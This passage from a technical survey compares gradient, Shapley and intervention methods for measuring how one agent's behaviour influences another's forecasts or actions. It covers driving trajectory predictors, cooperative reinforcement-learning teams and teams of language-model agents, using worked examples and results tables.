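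The rise at the end of the insertion test is also weaker evidence of a flaw than it appears, because the researchers sort the neighbours using the true future. Suppose that half of all drivers brake at a junction, but 80% do if the car ahead is slowing. A perfect predictor then raises the probability of braking from 0.5 to 0.8 when the car ahead slows. This increases the error in the 20% of those cases where the driver doesn't brake, so the car ahead counts as a Confounding Agent in them. Across all cases where the car ahead slows, the average NLL is 0.69 if the predictor is never given that car, 0.50 if it always is, and 0.32 if the car is removed only when it misleads. Adding the car back in the misleading cases therefore loses about half of the improvement, even though the predictor is perfect.

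Two other findings are harder to explain in this way. Harmful neighbours had a much stronger effect on new scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the model had memorised irrelevant details. Jost and colleagues also compared five QEANet models trained from different random seeds, and found that the same neighbours were helpful across models only about as often as chance would predict. Results for a single model were consistent when they repeated only the random sampling of its forecasts, so the differences came from training. However, they compared only the sign of each contribution, so results for the few neighbours with large effects might still be similar across models.

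Adding a module that limits how much information about neighbours reaches the rest of the network lowered the min-ADE of MTR from 0.673 to 0.664 and that of EDA from 0.654 to 0.640 on the full validation set. The neighbours that helped still differed between MTR models trained from different seeds.

### Dependence without benefit

Depending heavily on a neighbour can make a predictor less accurate, just as the simulated runner lost to a fallen blocker because it responded to the blocker's position. The weight a model gives another agent, which shows up as a large change in the forecast, therefore has to be measured separately from the benefit, which shows up as a fall in error.

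Jost and colleagues compared their scores with labels from *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), for which five people marked every road user that influenced the driver in each Waymo scene. The marked road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecast, and the unmarked ones matched chance. Jost and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't prioritise the relevant road users. But when they removed the marked ones, MTR's error changed by an average of 62%, compared with 13% for the unmarked ones, even though only about 13% of road users are marked. The model evidently gave the relevant road users much more weight, although it didn't always benefit from them.

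Averages over a dataset can also hide dependence. When Roelofs and colleagues removed all the unmarked road users, the average min-ADE of the predictor MultiPath++ rose by only 0.019 metres, from 0.376 to 0.395. The average absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, about seven times as much, because the forecast improved in 43% of scenes and got worse in most of the others. The near-zero differences in average error on the pedestrian benchmarks could hide similar changes. The social interaction score only partly guards against this, since it ignores neighbours that make the forecast worse.

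Comparing the outputs directly avoids the problem. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects one at a time from the camera images of a driving model and measures how far the model's average planned path moves. This method needs no true path and treats helpful and harmful dependence alike. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests SparseDrive, a network that plans a car's path, by replacing the internal vector for each detected road user with a neutral one. Road users judged physically able to affect the car, based on their speed, position and type, had 9.5 times as much influence on average as the others. In some frames, though, a road user judged unable to affect the car changed the plan as much as one that could. Suppressing these irrelevant road users changed the standard error measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the dependence.

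### What to put in a road user's place

Nobody can replay a real street without one of its pedestrians, so every measurement of this kind depends on a substitute.

| Substitute | What the result measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: cut the link or mark the road user as absent | The effect of its presence in the input | The scene may be emptier than any in training |
| A road user from another scene | The effect of this one compared with a typical one | It may overlap another car or leave the road |
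| The same road user on another plausible path | The effect of what it did | Someone has to model what else it might have done |
| A new simulation without it | The effect on how everyone would have moved | The answer depends on the simulator |

Makansi and colleagues prefer cutting the link to another agent because a replacement still gives the model a signal. They compared cutting the link with substituting random players from other games, using Trajectron++Edge on SportVU, and reached the same conclusions with both methods. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model on one dataset, where every scene has the same number of players. Street scenes vary far more. In language-model teams, *Agents that Matter* (2026) found that removing an agent and replacing it give different Shapley scores.

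Roelofs and colleagues found that their predictors became less reliable as they removed more irrelevant road users. Removing all of them changed the error by an average of 0.131 metres, compared with 0.051 metres when they removed only as many as there were marked road users. They suggest that scenes with few road users may be rare in the training data. If so, the experiment itself makes the predictors less reliable by giving them unfamiliar scenes. Some forecasts also began to break the rules of the road, as if the model had been using other cars to work out where it could drive. That would be a real dependence on the cars, but as markers of the road and not on what they were doing.

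Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, observed the same effect in actual driving policies. When they removed all other vehicles from a simulation, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although driving should have become easier. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues interpret it as spurious dependence on other vehicles, and think it probably arises because the dataset has few scenes with a lone car.

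One remedy is to remove road users at random during training, so that the training data includes scenes with gaps. Roelofs and colleagues dropped stationary road users with a probability of 0.1, which reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres in one model and made its forecasts more accurate. But as with the retrained image classifiers, the result applies to the retrained model, not the original.

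Deleting a road user from a recording also leaves its effects on everyone else in place. A car that braked for a pedestrian still brakes after the pedestrian disappears. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, avoided this by rerunning a crowd simulation without the agent. They found that some agents affected the target only through another agent, and human labellers may overlook these. Removing more than two agents that had no individual effect often changed the target's path. Two pedestrians blocking a road are redundant in this way, like the two readings in policy A. Some of the sensitivity to "irrelevant" road users that Roelofs and colleagues reported may therefore have been correct.

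### Ten neighbours: the cost of each method

With ten neighbours, exact Shapley values take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs of the predictor, or 2,048 if the target's own past is an eleventh feature. Jost and colleagues reduce the number by sampling random orders of the neighbours and adding them one by one. The runs with no neighbours and with all ten are the same for every order, so each order adds nine new runs. Twenty orders take 182 runs, and 100 orders take 902, close to the 1,024 needed for exact values.

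Sampling becomes worthwhile in busier scenes. Jost and colleagues limited their analysis of MTR and EDA to at most 24 neighbours. With 24, computing exact values would take 16.8 million runs, while sampling 100 orders takes 2,302. With 100 orders, the standard error of a neighbour's score is a tenth of the standard deviation of its contributions across orders.

The gradient takes about as much compute as three runs of the predictor, however many neighbours there are. For ten neighbours, exact Shapley values take roughly 340 times as much compute as the gradient, and estimating them from 20 sampled orders takes about 60 times as much. Removing the neighbours one at a time takes 11 runs, which may be enough if neighbours rarely duplicate or depend on each other.

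### The missing comparison with gradients

No published study appears to compare gradient and Shapley scores on trajectory predictors. Jost and colleagues justify using Shapley values partly by citing the randomisation tests that some saliency methods failed. The vanilla gradient passed those tests, but they did not try it on their own models. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) compares two of the relevant methods, but on simulated data unrelated to traffic.

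A fair comparison must use the same change for both methods. The derivative with respect to a neighbour's position measures the effect of moving it slightly, whereas the Shapley scores measure the effect of removing it. One can instead differentiate with respect to the link Aⱼ. For n neighbours and the averaging formula above, the gradient predicts that cutting the link will change Ē by (Ē − Eⱼ)/n, while the true change is (Ē − Eⱼ)/(n − 1). The estimate is 90% of the true change with ten neighbours and half of it with two. With one neighbour, Eⱼ equals Ē and the gradient is zero, although cutting the link removes all the information about neighbours. The final part of the network can add more error if it saturates.

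*SCOUT* (2021) applied integrated gradients to the links in its own predictor. In four example scenes, the strongest links looked sensible, such as the one between a truck and the car in front of it, and the results resembled the model's attention weights. Some parked cars also received weight, perhaps because they mark the edge of the road. The study did not check the scores by removing road users.

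*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) uses gradients to identify which forecasts matter most to a self-driving car. It differentiates a planning cost, which is high when the car risks a collision, with respect to the forecast positions of other road users. In a simple example, the gradient distinguished a dangerous error from a harmless one. Two forecasts of an oncoming vehicle were equally inaccurate, but the gradient was 0.90 for the one that veered into the car's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away.

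*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, by McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), comes closest to a direct comparison. They trained pedestrian predictors to be most accurate about the pedestrians who mattered most to a simulated car, and tried several ways of weighting each pedestrian. One used the gradient of the car's controls with respect to the forecast paths. Another replaced one pedestrian's path at a time with ten sampled alternatives and took the largest change in the controls.

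With gradient weights, the car completed 94 of 100 test drives and hit a pedestrian in 4. With the replacement weights, it completed 99 and hit a pedestrian in 1. McAllister and colleagues argue that a gradient can mislead if it changes sharply across the possible paths. A small sideways step by a pedestrian on the pavement may not affect the car, while crossing the road may affect it a lot, and ten sampled paths are more likely to include the crossing. But a difference of three collisions in 100 drives could easily be due to chance. A version that used the average change instead of the largest did no better than the gradient, with 93 completed drives and 7 collisions. The experiment tests which weights train a better predictor, so it can't show which ones describe the car's controls more accurately.

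The missing comparison between gradients and exact Shapley values would need little compute. For 200 scenes with ten neighbours each, the Shapley values would take 204,800 runs of a predictor, and the gradients would take 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Scoring the forecast itself as well as its error would show whether the gradient identifies the neighbours that a model depends on, the ones that improve its accuracy, or neither.

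## Cooperating learners: influence between teammates

Researchers who train a team of agents in simulation have every agent's policy, so they can replace a teammate's action with another it could have taken and see how the observing agent's action probabilities change. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) builds a measure of influence from this comparison and uses it as an extra reward in training.

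Their main games, Cleanup and Harvest, each have five agents that collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and in Harvest they stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. In the basic version of the method, some agents act first and the others see those actions before choosing their own. For a teammate k that acts first and an observing agent j, the measure is:

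influence of k on j = D_KL( π_j(· | a, s) ‖ Σ p(a′) π_j(· | a′, s) )

Here a is the action k took, s is the rest of j's observation, and the sum runs over every action a′ that k could have taken, each weighted by its probability p(a′) under k's policy. The sum is therefore j's average policy, not conditioned on k's action. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). If j has a memory, the experimenter must hold that fixed too, because it also affects j's choice.

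Suppose a partner signals either "go" or "wait", and the agent then lifts a crate with probability 0.9 after "go" and 0.2 after "wait". If the partner sends both signals equally often, the agent's average probability of lifting is 0.55. The influence of "go" is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45), or about 0.29. The table compares this partner with one that nearly always signals "go".

| Partner signals "go" | Average probability of lifting | Influence of "go" | Influence of "wait" | Average influence |
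|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 95% of the time | 0.865 | 0.006 | 1.13 | 0.06 |

The agent's policy is the same in both rows, but the influence of "go" falls by a factor of about 50 because the measure also depends on how surprising the partner's action is. This dependence suits a training reward, and Jaques and colleagues prove that the measure's average equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in a given situation. To measure only how much the policy weights the partner's action, it is better to give every alternative action the same probability, or to report that the signal changes the probability of lifting by 0.7.

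The measured influence also depends on how the policies are compared. Selmonaj and colleagues use the entropy of the teammates' policies, which measures how uncertain their choices are. If an action by k changes j's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy stays the same, so an entropy score shows no effect, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is 1.76 nats.

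Jaques and colleagues checked their measure in a small world where one agent could eat apples or open a box that trapped its teammate. Agents trained only on apples never opened the box. Agents trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, and the measured influence spiked when they did. The measure therefore detects an action with an obvious effect, but this is little evidence of how well it ranks ordinary actions. It also doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, and the researchers acknowledge that one agent may influence another in an uncooperative way.

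When the agents could send messages, influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Averaging over a whole episode would hide most of this variation.

### Why a few discrete actions favour enumeration

Trying every action is exact because it covers everything the teammate could have done. The crate example takes two runs of the policy. With four teammates who each have five actions, it takes 17 runs to cover every change by one teammate at a time and 625 to cover every combination.

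A derivative is harder to interpret when signals are one-hot coded, with "go" as (1, 0) and "wait" as (0, 1). The derivative with respect to the first number describes what happens at (1.01, 0), which is not an action. The difference between the two derivatives may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of switching signals.

Suppose the agent's logit for lifting is 2.2g − 1.4w, where g and w are the two numbers in the code. The probability of lifting is then 0.9 after "go" and 0.2 after "wait". At "go", the derivatives are 2.2 and −1.4, so the estimated effect of switching to "wait" is −3.6, which is correct. Now add 3.6 × g × w to the logit. The product is zero for both signals, so the policy behaves the same. But the derivative with respect to w at "go" becomes 2.2, so the estimated effect of switching becomes 0.

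Because g and w are never both above zero in training, more training cannot rule out the extra term. Enumeration is unaffected because it uses only the two valid codes. Derivatives make more sense when the teammate's action is continuous, such as a steering angle, because nearby values are then also valid actions and they cannot all be enumerated.

### Splitting a team's value

Enumeration also works on value estimates. In *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024) define one agent's influence on another as the difference between the second agent's highest and lowest expected return when only the first agent's action varies. They prove that the error in average influence is at most twice the largest error in the value estimate, so if a learned value is never wrong by more than 0.5, the average influence is wrong by at most 1.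 Gradients have no comparable guarantee, as the stand-in networks showed.

Yang and colleagues split a team's value among its members using integrated gradients along the recorded episode. Their method, Q-value Path Decomposition (QPD), starts from a critic, a network that predicts the team's future reward Q from all the agents' observations and actions. If x(u) is the list of those inputs at step u, and Xᵢ is the part that belongs to agent i, then agent i's credit at step t is:

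creditᵢ = Σ over steps u ≥ t, Σ over features j in Xᵢ of [xⱼ(u) − xⱼ(u+1)] × average of ∂Q/∂xⱼ between x(u+1) and x(u)

The baseline is the end of the episode, where Q is zero, so the credits add up to the predicted reward at step t.

Even with the same critic, the credit each agent gets for the present situation can depend on the order of later events. Suppose Q = x₁ × x₂, with one feature for each of two agents, and both features are now 1 and will be 0 at the end. If agent 1's feature drops first, agent 1 gets all the credit, because Q is already zero when agent 2's feature drops. If agent 2's feature drops first, agent 2 gets all the credit. If both features fall together at the same rate, each agent gets half.

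Yang and colleagues trained each agent's own value network to predict that agent's credit, then tested the agents in StarCraft II battles against the game's built-in opponent. The table gives median win rates. QMIX combines the agents' value estimates so that the team's value never falls when one agent's estimate rises. COMA uses counterfactuals, comparing the value of an agent's action with the average value over the actions it could have taken.

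| Units on each side | QPD | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 95% | 100% | 91% |
| 8 Marines | 94% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 95% | 100% | 66% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 85% | 16% | 0% |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 92% | 89% | 30% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

QPD did slightly worse than QMIX in the three easiest battles and far better in one of the harder ones. It also beat COMA in five of the six, but this isn't a fair comparison of gradients and counterfactuals, because COMA trains policies directly while QPD trains value networks on stored games, and because the figures for COMA, like those for QMIX, come from an earlier report on the benchmark.

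In a more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues varied how many gradients QPD averaged between neighbouring time steps. Training was unstable and win rates were low with very few gradients, but five worked about as well as 10 or 25. More accurate integration seems to have produced better training targets. They didn't compare the credits with the change in the critic's output when an agent's action is replaced, which would have tested the attribution itself.

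An agent's credit for value also differs from its weight in a teammate's policy. Two robots that clean separate rooms can each earn half of the team's value without observing each other. Conversely, an agent might copy every turn its teammate makes while both wait for apples to grow. The teammate then has great weight in the agent's policy, but the copying adds nothing to the reward. In QPD, Xᵢ includes everything agent i observes, so a change in a teammate's position that agent i sees can count towards agent i's credit.

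### Tracing a failure back to its source

*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find which agent in a team failed first. This can be difficult because an agent that reacts strongly to a teammate's mistake may show signs of trouble before the teammate does.

Their first stage tests whether each agent's policy is close to changing its mind. It takes the action the policy currently prefers, a\*, and computes J(o) = −ln π(a\* | o) from the agent's observation o. It then changes the observation by a small amount η and measures how far J departs from the straight-line prediction:

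remainder = J(o + η) − J(o) − ∇J(o) · η

The method flags an agent when its remainder goes well outside the range recorded in games without failures. The first agent flagged is the initial suspect.

This test detects when an agent is near a switching point. Policy C, for example, lifts the crate once the partner's signal p passes 0.5. For a change of 0.05, the remainder is 0.12 at p = 0.5 and about 0.00002 at p = 1. The test would not flag an agent that was fully committed to a bad action.

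The second stage looks for a teammate that may have caused the trouble. It defines a cost for each agent i as the negative of the return predicted by that agent's critic. For a teammate j, let g be the derivative of that cost with respect to j's action and H the matrix of second derivatives. The sign of gᵀHg shows whether the cost accelerates or levels off as j's action moves in the most harmful direction. If the action is a single number a, then at a = 1 a cost of a² gives +8 and a cost of √a gives about −0.06.

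For each teammate, the method adds up how abnormal that teammate's own remainder was over recent steps, counting only steps where gᵀHg was positive. It moves to the teammate with the largest total and repeats the search from there until no teammate has a significant total. The total does not depend on the size of g, so a teammate with almost no effect on the critic counts as much as one with a large effect, provided the curvature gᵀHg is positive.

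The table shows results from Simple Spread, in which agents must spread out over several landmarks, and from a StarCraft battle with three units on each side. The agents were trained with MADDPG and HATRPO. In each episode, the researchers made one agent take its worst action. In one example, they attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7. The second stage then identified agent 3 as the source.

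| Game and algorithm | Correct after first stage | Wrong suspects corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
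| StarCraft, HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The first stage accounts for most of the accuracy, and it doesn't measure influence between agents. In StarCraft with MADDPG, accuracy would have risen to 95.3% if the second stage had corrected 70.8% of all the errors, but it rose only to 88.2%. Either most of the errors were of a kind that the 70.8% doesn't cover, or the second stage also replaced some correct suspects with wrong ones.

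Shefin and colleagues did not compare their method with any other, reasoning that earlier work detects abnormal behaviour without identifying its source. But they had every agent's policy and had forced one agent to take a bad action, so they could have tested a simple alternative: looking for the first agent whose action had a very low probability under its own policy. That might work just as well against this attack.

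Their other experiment tests the derivatives by intervention. For each pair of agents, they made the same attack at two moments in the same episode, one when the critic's derivative was large and gᵀHg was positive, and one when the derivative was small and gᵀHg was zero or negative. The table shows how often the attack at the large-derivative moment did more damage, by three measures. Chance would give about 50%.

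| Game and algorithm | Larger fall in reward | Larger fall in predicted value | Longer instability in the teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 48.4% | 51.2% | 77.7% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 62.3% | 59.6% | 74.0% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 51.2% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 56.6% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| StarCraft, MADDPG | 47.7% | 53.2% | 54.5% |
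| StarCraft, HATRPO | 52.7% | 45.7% | 59.7% |

In Simple Spread, the derivatives clearly predicted which attack would keep the teammate unstable for longer, but in StarCraft they were only slightly better than guessing. StarCraft's actions are discrete, so the method has to replace them with smooth approximations before it can differentiate, and the researchers suggest that this adds noise with MADDPG.

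Shefin and colleagues interpret the weak results for value and reward as a sign that performance measures miss vulnerabilities. But they used the derivative of predicted value, which ought to be best at predicting changes in value. It did so clearly only for HATRPO in Simple Spread. The results therefore support using these derivatives to find moments when a teammate is easily unsettled, but give much less support for using them to find moments when it can be harmed.

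### When a teammate's action tracks the state

The data used to train a model can also make its gradients unreliable. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) asked which parts of an agent's observation its own actions affect. They added decoy variables that the agent couldn't influence to simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged body walk. Many of the decoys resembled real variables in scale and rate of change.

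The gradient method used a network trained to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. It ranked the variables by the average size of their derivatives with respect to the action, then selected as many as the agent truly controlled. The F1 score, which combines the share of selections that are right with the share of true variables found, was between 0.44 and 0.50, and about half of the selected variables were decoys. Agents trained on the selected variables earned 5 points in a reaching task where agents given only the true variables earned 925.

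Liu and colleagues attribute this to decoys that moved together with the true variables, but one of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They created a hidden process that could disturb the agent's actions, drive 12 of the decoys, or both. When it did both, it was a confounder, a common cause that made the decoys correlate with actions that didn't affect them. The table gives average F1 scores over three tasks.

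| Method | Hidden process does neither | Hidden process does both |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a learned model | 0.563 | 0.457 |
| Mutual information with actions | 0.919 | 0.403 |
| Randomised actions | 0.934 | 0.949 |

The confounder lowered the gradient's score by about 0.1, but the score was already poor without it. Mutual information scored well on the same unconfounded data, so simple association was enough to tell most decoys from true variables. The gradient method must therefore have had another weakness, perhaps errors in the learned model or differences in the variables' scales. The effect of confounding is clearer in mutual information's score, which fell by more than half.

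The same problem arises between teammates. Suppose an agent lifts a crate whenever its own sensor s shows that the crate is ready, and ignores its partner's signal p. The partner has a similar sensor, so p equals s 98% of the time. Someone who only watches the team will find that p predicts the lift almost perfectly, although the crate's readiness causes both.

The agent's actual policy is f = s, so its derivative with respect to p is correctly 0, however closely the two inputs move together. A stand-in trained on recorded games can easily have the wrong derivative. The function 0.5s + 0.5p has a mean squared error of only 0.005 on those games, because it errs only in the 2% of cases where the inputs differ. But its derivative with respect to p is 0.5, which gives the partner half the weight.

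Randomising the partner's signal, p, removes its correlation with s. If p is a coin toss, it differs from s half the time, and the stand-in's error rises 25-fold to 0.125. A stand-in retrained on these games could fit them well only by ignoring p. Liu and colleagues apply the same principle by comparing ordinary runs with runs in which the agent acts at random, and keeping the variables whose behaviour changes. When the actions are random, a hidden cause can't affect them, so it can't create a correlation between them and the decoys.

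The policy may have learned to use p instead of s, like the Pong agents that followed the rival's paddle instead of the ball. Both the policy's own gradient and a direct intervention on p would then correctly show that the policy depends on p.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes signals that seemed to matter but mostly didn't. Two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose actions. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action, with a mutual information of 0.202 in the smallest game. But the figure was still 0.198 when the researchers trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so the messages' usefulness cannot explain the correlation. The network used the same internal layers to choose messages and actions, and the correlation nearly disappeared when the researchers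 gave each its own layers.

To test whether the receiver responded to the message, the researchers changed it and recomputed the receiver's action probabilities. In 89% of the smallest games and over 99% of the largest, the resulting score was within 2% of its value for a message with no effect. The receiver could already infer from the payoff table most of what it could have learned from the message about the sender's action.

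Association can miss influence as well. If a receiver copies the sender in half of all games and does the opposite in the rest, its action depends completely on the message, but the two are uncorrelated over all games. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message within each game. They also warn against replacing messages with zeros, which may be unlike the inputs the network was trained on.

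Recorded play can sometimes be enough to measure influence, because a policy that chooses at random among its actions provides some of its own randomisation. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) estimate whether agent j affects agent i by checking whether i's next state helps reveal j's action. If j acts only on its current observation, any variation in its actions given that observation is random, so no hidden cause can explain the link. But if j has a memory, an earlier event may have affected both agents. The resulting map of which agents affect which improved training in a food-gathering game but not in a simplified version of StarCraft.

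Interventions can also miss influence if the experimenter measures the wrong outcome. The test by Liu and colleagues measures how much each variable changes from one moment to the next. When they added six variables whose average level responded to the agent's actions but whose step-by-step changes did not, the test detected none of them in the reaching task and less than 7% of them in the other two. With a comparison of average levels added, it detected all of them. A test of a teammate's influence could fail in the same way if it recorded only the observing agent's most likely action, because lifting would still be the most likely action after a signal lowered its probability from 0.9 to 0.6.

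## Language-model agents reading each other's messages

When the policy is a language model, the other agent's action can be a message hundreds of tokens long, and the action block is the part of the receiver's input that holds the message. An experimenter can try every action in a simple game where a teammate has only five, for example, but can't try every possible message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, changing a single token in a 100-token message gives about 10 million alternatives, most of them nonsense.

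Gradients have a related problem. The output has a derivative with respect to each token's embedding (the numbers that represent it), but the input contains only the embeddings of real tokens. No other word's embedding is a tiny step from that of "book", and changing "book" to "cancel" moves the embedding a long way. Using a gradient to estimate the effect of that change risks large errors, as attribution patching does inside a model.

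### Gradient-Based Connections

Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026), in *GBC*, use gradients to decide which messages mattered in a team of language models, and then to improve the team. The agents work in a fixed order. Each one reads a prompt describing its role, followed by the outputs of earlier agents. Their method, Gradient-Based Connections, starts from the probability that a receiver writes exactly the output O that it did write:

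P = Π p(w | everything the receiver has read and written before w), over all tokens w in O

For each token i in a sender's message, with embedding eᵢ, the method computes the gradient ∂P/∂eᵢ, which has one number per dimension of the embedding. It reduces the gradient to a single score, either the sum of its absolute values or its product with the embedding. It then takes the mean or the maximum of these scores over the message, which gives four possible weights for each sender.

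The probability P of a long output is extremely small. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9, P is about 10⁻⁴⁶. This doesn't affect the ranking of senders, because the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, and P is the same for every sender to that receiver. But it means weights for different outputs can't be compared.

The four weights can easily give conflicting results. Suppose a hotel agent sends four tokens with gradient sizes of 6, 1, 1 and 0 and products of 2, 1, 1 and 0. A train agent sends two tokens with sizes of 3 and 3 and products of 3 and −3.

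| Weight | Hotel agent | Train agent | Sender kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 2 | 3 | Train |
| Maximum size | 6 | 3 | Hotel |
| Mean product | 1 | 0 | Hotel |
| Maximum product | 2 | 3 | Train |

Averaging the token scores understates the influence of a long message with one decisive word, while taking the maximum ignores the rest of the message. Scores computed as gradient times embedding can be positive or negative, so they can cancel in the mean. They also measure each token against an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

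By default, the method keeps only the sender with the highest weight for each output. It links these senders into chains from the final answer back to the original request, and attaches a written comparison of the team's answer with the correct one. GPT-4 uses the chains to revise the agents' prompts, mostly by adding warnings about the mistakes it finds. If an output required both of two messages, as in policy B, the chain contains only one of them.

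The role prompt isn't another agent's message, so the method processes it without storing the values the backward pass would need. If the prompt takes up 3,000 of the receiver's 4,000 input tokens, this saves about three quarters of the memory used for those values. Ten rounds of revision still took about 16 hours with a 70-billion-parameter model on four graphics cards.

### The same four weights in two models

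The main test used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a user asks for hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. A manager agent assigns each request to a specialist for that service, and a responder writes the reply. Yang and colleagues used 30 training samples, revising the prompts after every 3, and evaluated the teams on 100 dialogues.

The table gives two of their measures. Success is the percentage of dialogues in which the system finds a suitable option and supplies everything the user asked for. Joint goal accuracy is the percentage of turns at which the system's record of the user's wishes is entirely correct.

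| System | Llama-3.3-70B, success | Llama-3.3-70B, joint goal accuracy | Qwen-3-32B, success | Qwen-3-32B, joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71 | 40.3 | 40 | 44.4 |
| Team, original prompts | 57 | 24.3 | 80 | 28.9 |
| Team, mean size | 7 | 28.6 | 94 | 54.4 |
| Team, maximum size | 54 | 36.7 | 95 | 53.0 |
| Team, mean product | 59 | 39.0 | 83 | 51.9 |
| Team, maximum product | 62 | 38.9 | 86 | 51.0 |

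In the robot games, three gradient methods produced equally good attackers. Here, mean gradient size gave Qwen its best joint goal accuracy and nearly its best success score, but left the Llama team almost unable to complete a dialogue. The Llama team's record of the user's wishes also improved, so the revised prompts probably broke a later step, such as the search or the reply.

It's unclear how much of this collapse the weight caused, because the paper reports only one optimisation for each combination, and a single bad edit by GPT-4 could have the same effect. With 100 dialogues, a success score near 60 has a standard error of about 5 points, so the other three Llama teams can't be distinguished from the original one. None of them did as well as a single Llama agent.

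Yang and colleagues explain the results by the quality of the attributions. They count an attribution as accurate if the chain includes the specialists for the services discussed in the dialogue. By this measure, the two weights based on gradient size were the most accurate for both models, and they also led to the best Qwen teams. For Llama, however, more accurate attributions went with worse teams, since both product-based weights beat both size-based weights on success and joint goal accuracy.

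The accuracy measure is also flawed because it checks whether the chain includes the specialist that should have mattered, not whether that specialist's message affected the receiver. Errors involving the wrong service were among the most common in these teams. If the responder relied on the train agent when the user wanted a hotel, a correct attribution would name the train agent but be scored as wrong.

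A second test used the retail tasks in τ-bench, where agents look up and change customers' orders. The researchers revised the prompts after each of 10 training tasks. Qwen's overall score rose from 13.0% to 24.3% when the weight was maximum size or mean product, but only to 13.9% with mean size, which had worked well on MultiWOZ. Llama's score rose from 6.1% to between 8.7% and 9.6%. These percentages fit a test set of 115 tasks, which would mean Llama went from completing 7 tasks to completing 10 or 11.

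The experiments also lack a control that randomly chooses which sender to keep, comparable to the random scores in Wu and colleagues' attack. GPT-4 receives the correct answers as well as the chains, so it might have improved the prompts without any attribution.

### Testing the scores on text

Evidence is mixed on whether gradients identify the tokens a language model relies on. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested the vanilla gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They randomly blanked out token embeddings, with probabilities based on each token's attribution score, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

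An earlier version of this test favoured methods with high average scores, because they kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked above the vanilla gradient, which kept 21. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the words.

The vanilla gradient then did better than random scores at finding words that were sufficient for the prediction, both in the first model (0.500 to 0.427) and in the second (0.467 to 0.365). It was also better at finding words whose removal changed the prediction in the first model (0.878 to 0.779), but not in the second (0.490 to 0.499). Most methods had an advantage in the sufficiency test only when more than half of the words remained.

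These tests rank words within a text, whereas Gradient-Based Connections ranks whole messages, which may be easier. A developer could check that ranking by deleting one sender's message at a time and computing how much less probable the receiver's original output becomes. Because that output is already known, the check takes one forward pass per sender. It would show whether the message with the highest gradient weight also has the largest effect. Yang and colleagues did not report this comparison.

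The result would still depend on whether the developer masks the message or replaces it, a problem that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes for deletion tests on text.

### Editing a message and blocking attention to it

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of messages by changing them. Three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's responses and answered again. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered the question the same number of times without seeing the others' responses. The experiments covered 2,400 questions and three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters each.

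Suppose a receiver first answered X and a peer answered Y. The researchers measured the margin:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

A message that raises the margin m by 1 multiplies the ratio of Y's probability to X's by about 2.7. The researchers replaced each peer's message with only its final answer, or with only its reasoning, and compared m with its value when the receiver saw no peers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised m by 0.59, the reasoning alone by 1.31 and the full message by 1.95. The reasoning had more influence than the answer, and the sum of their separate effects, 1.90, was close to the effect of the full message.

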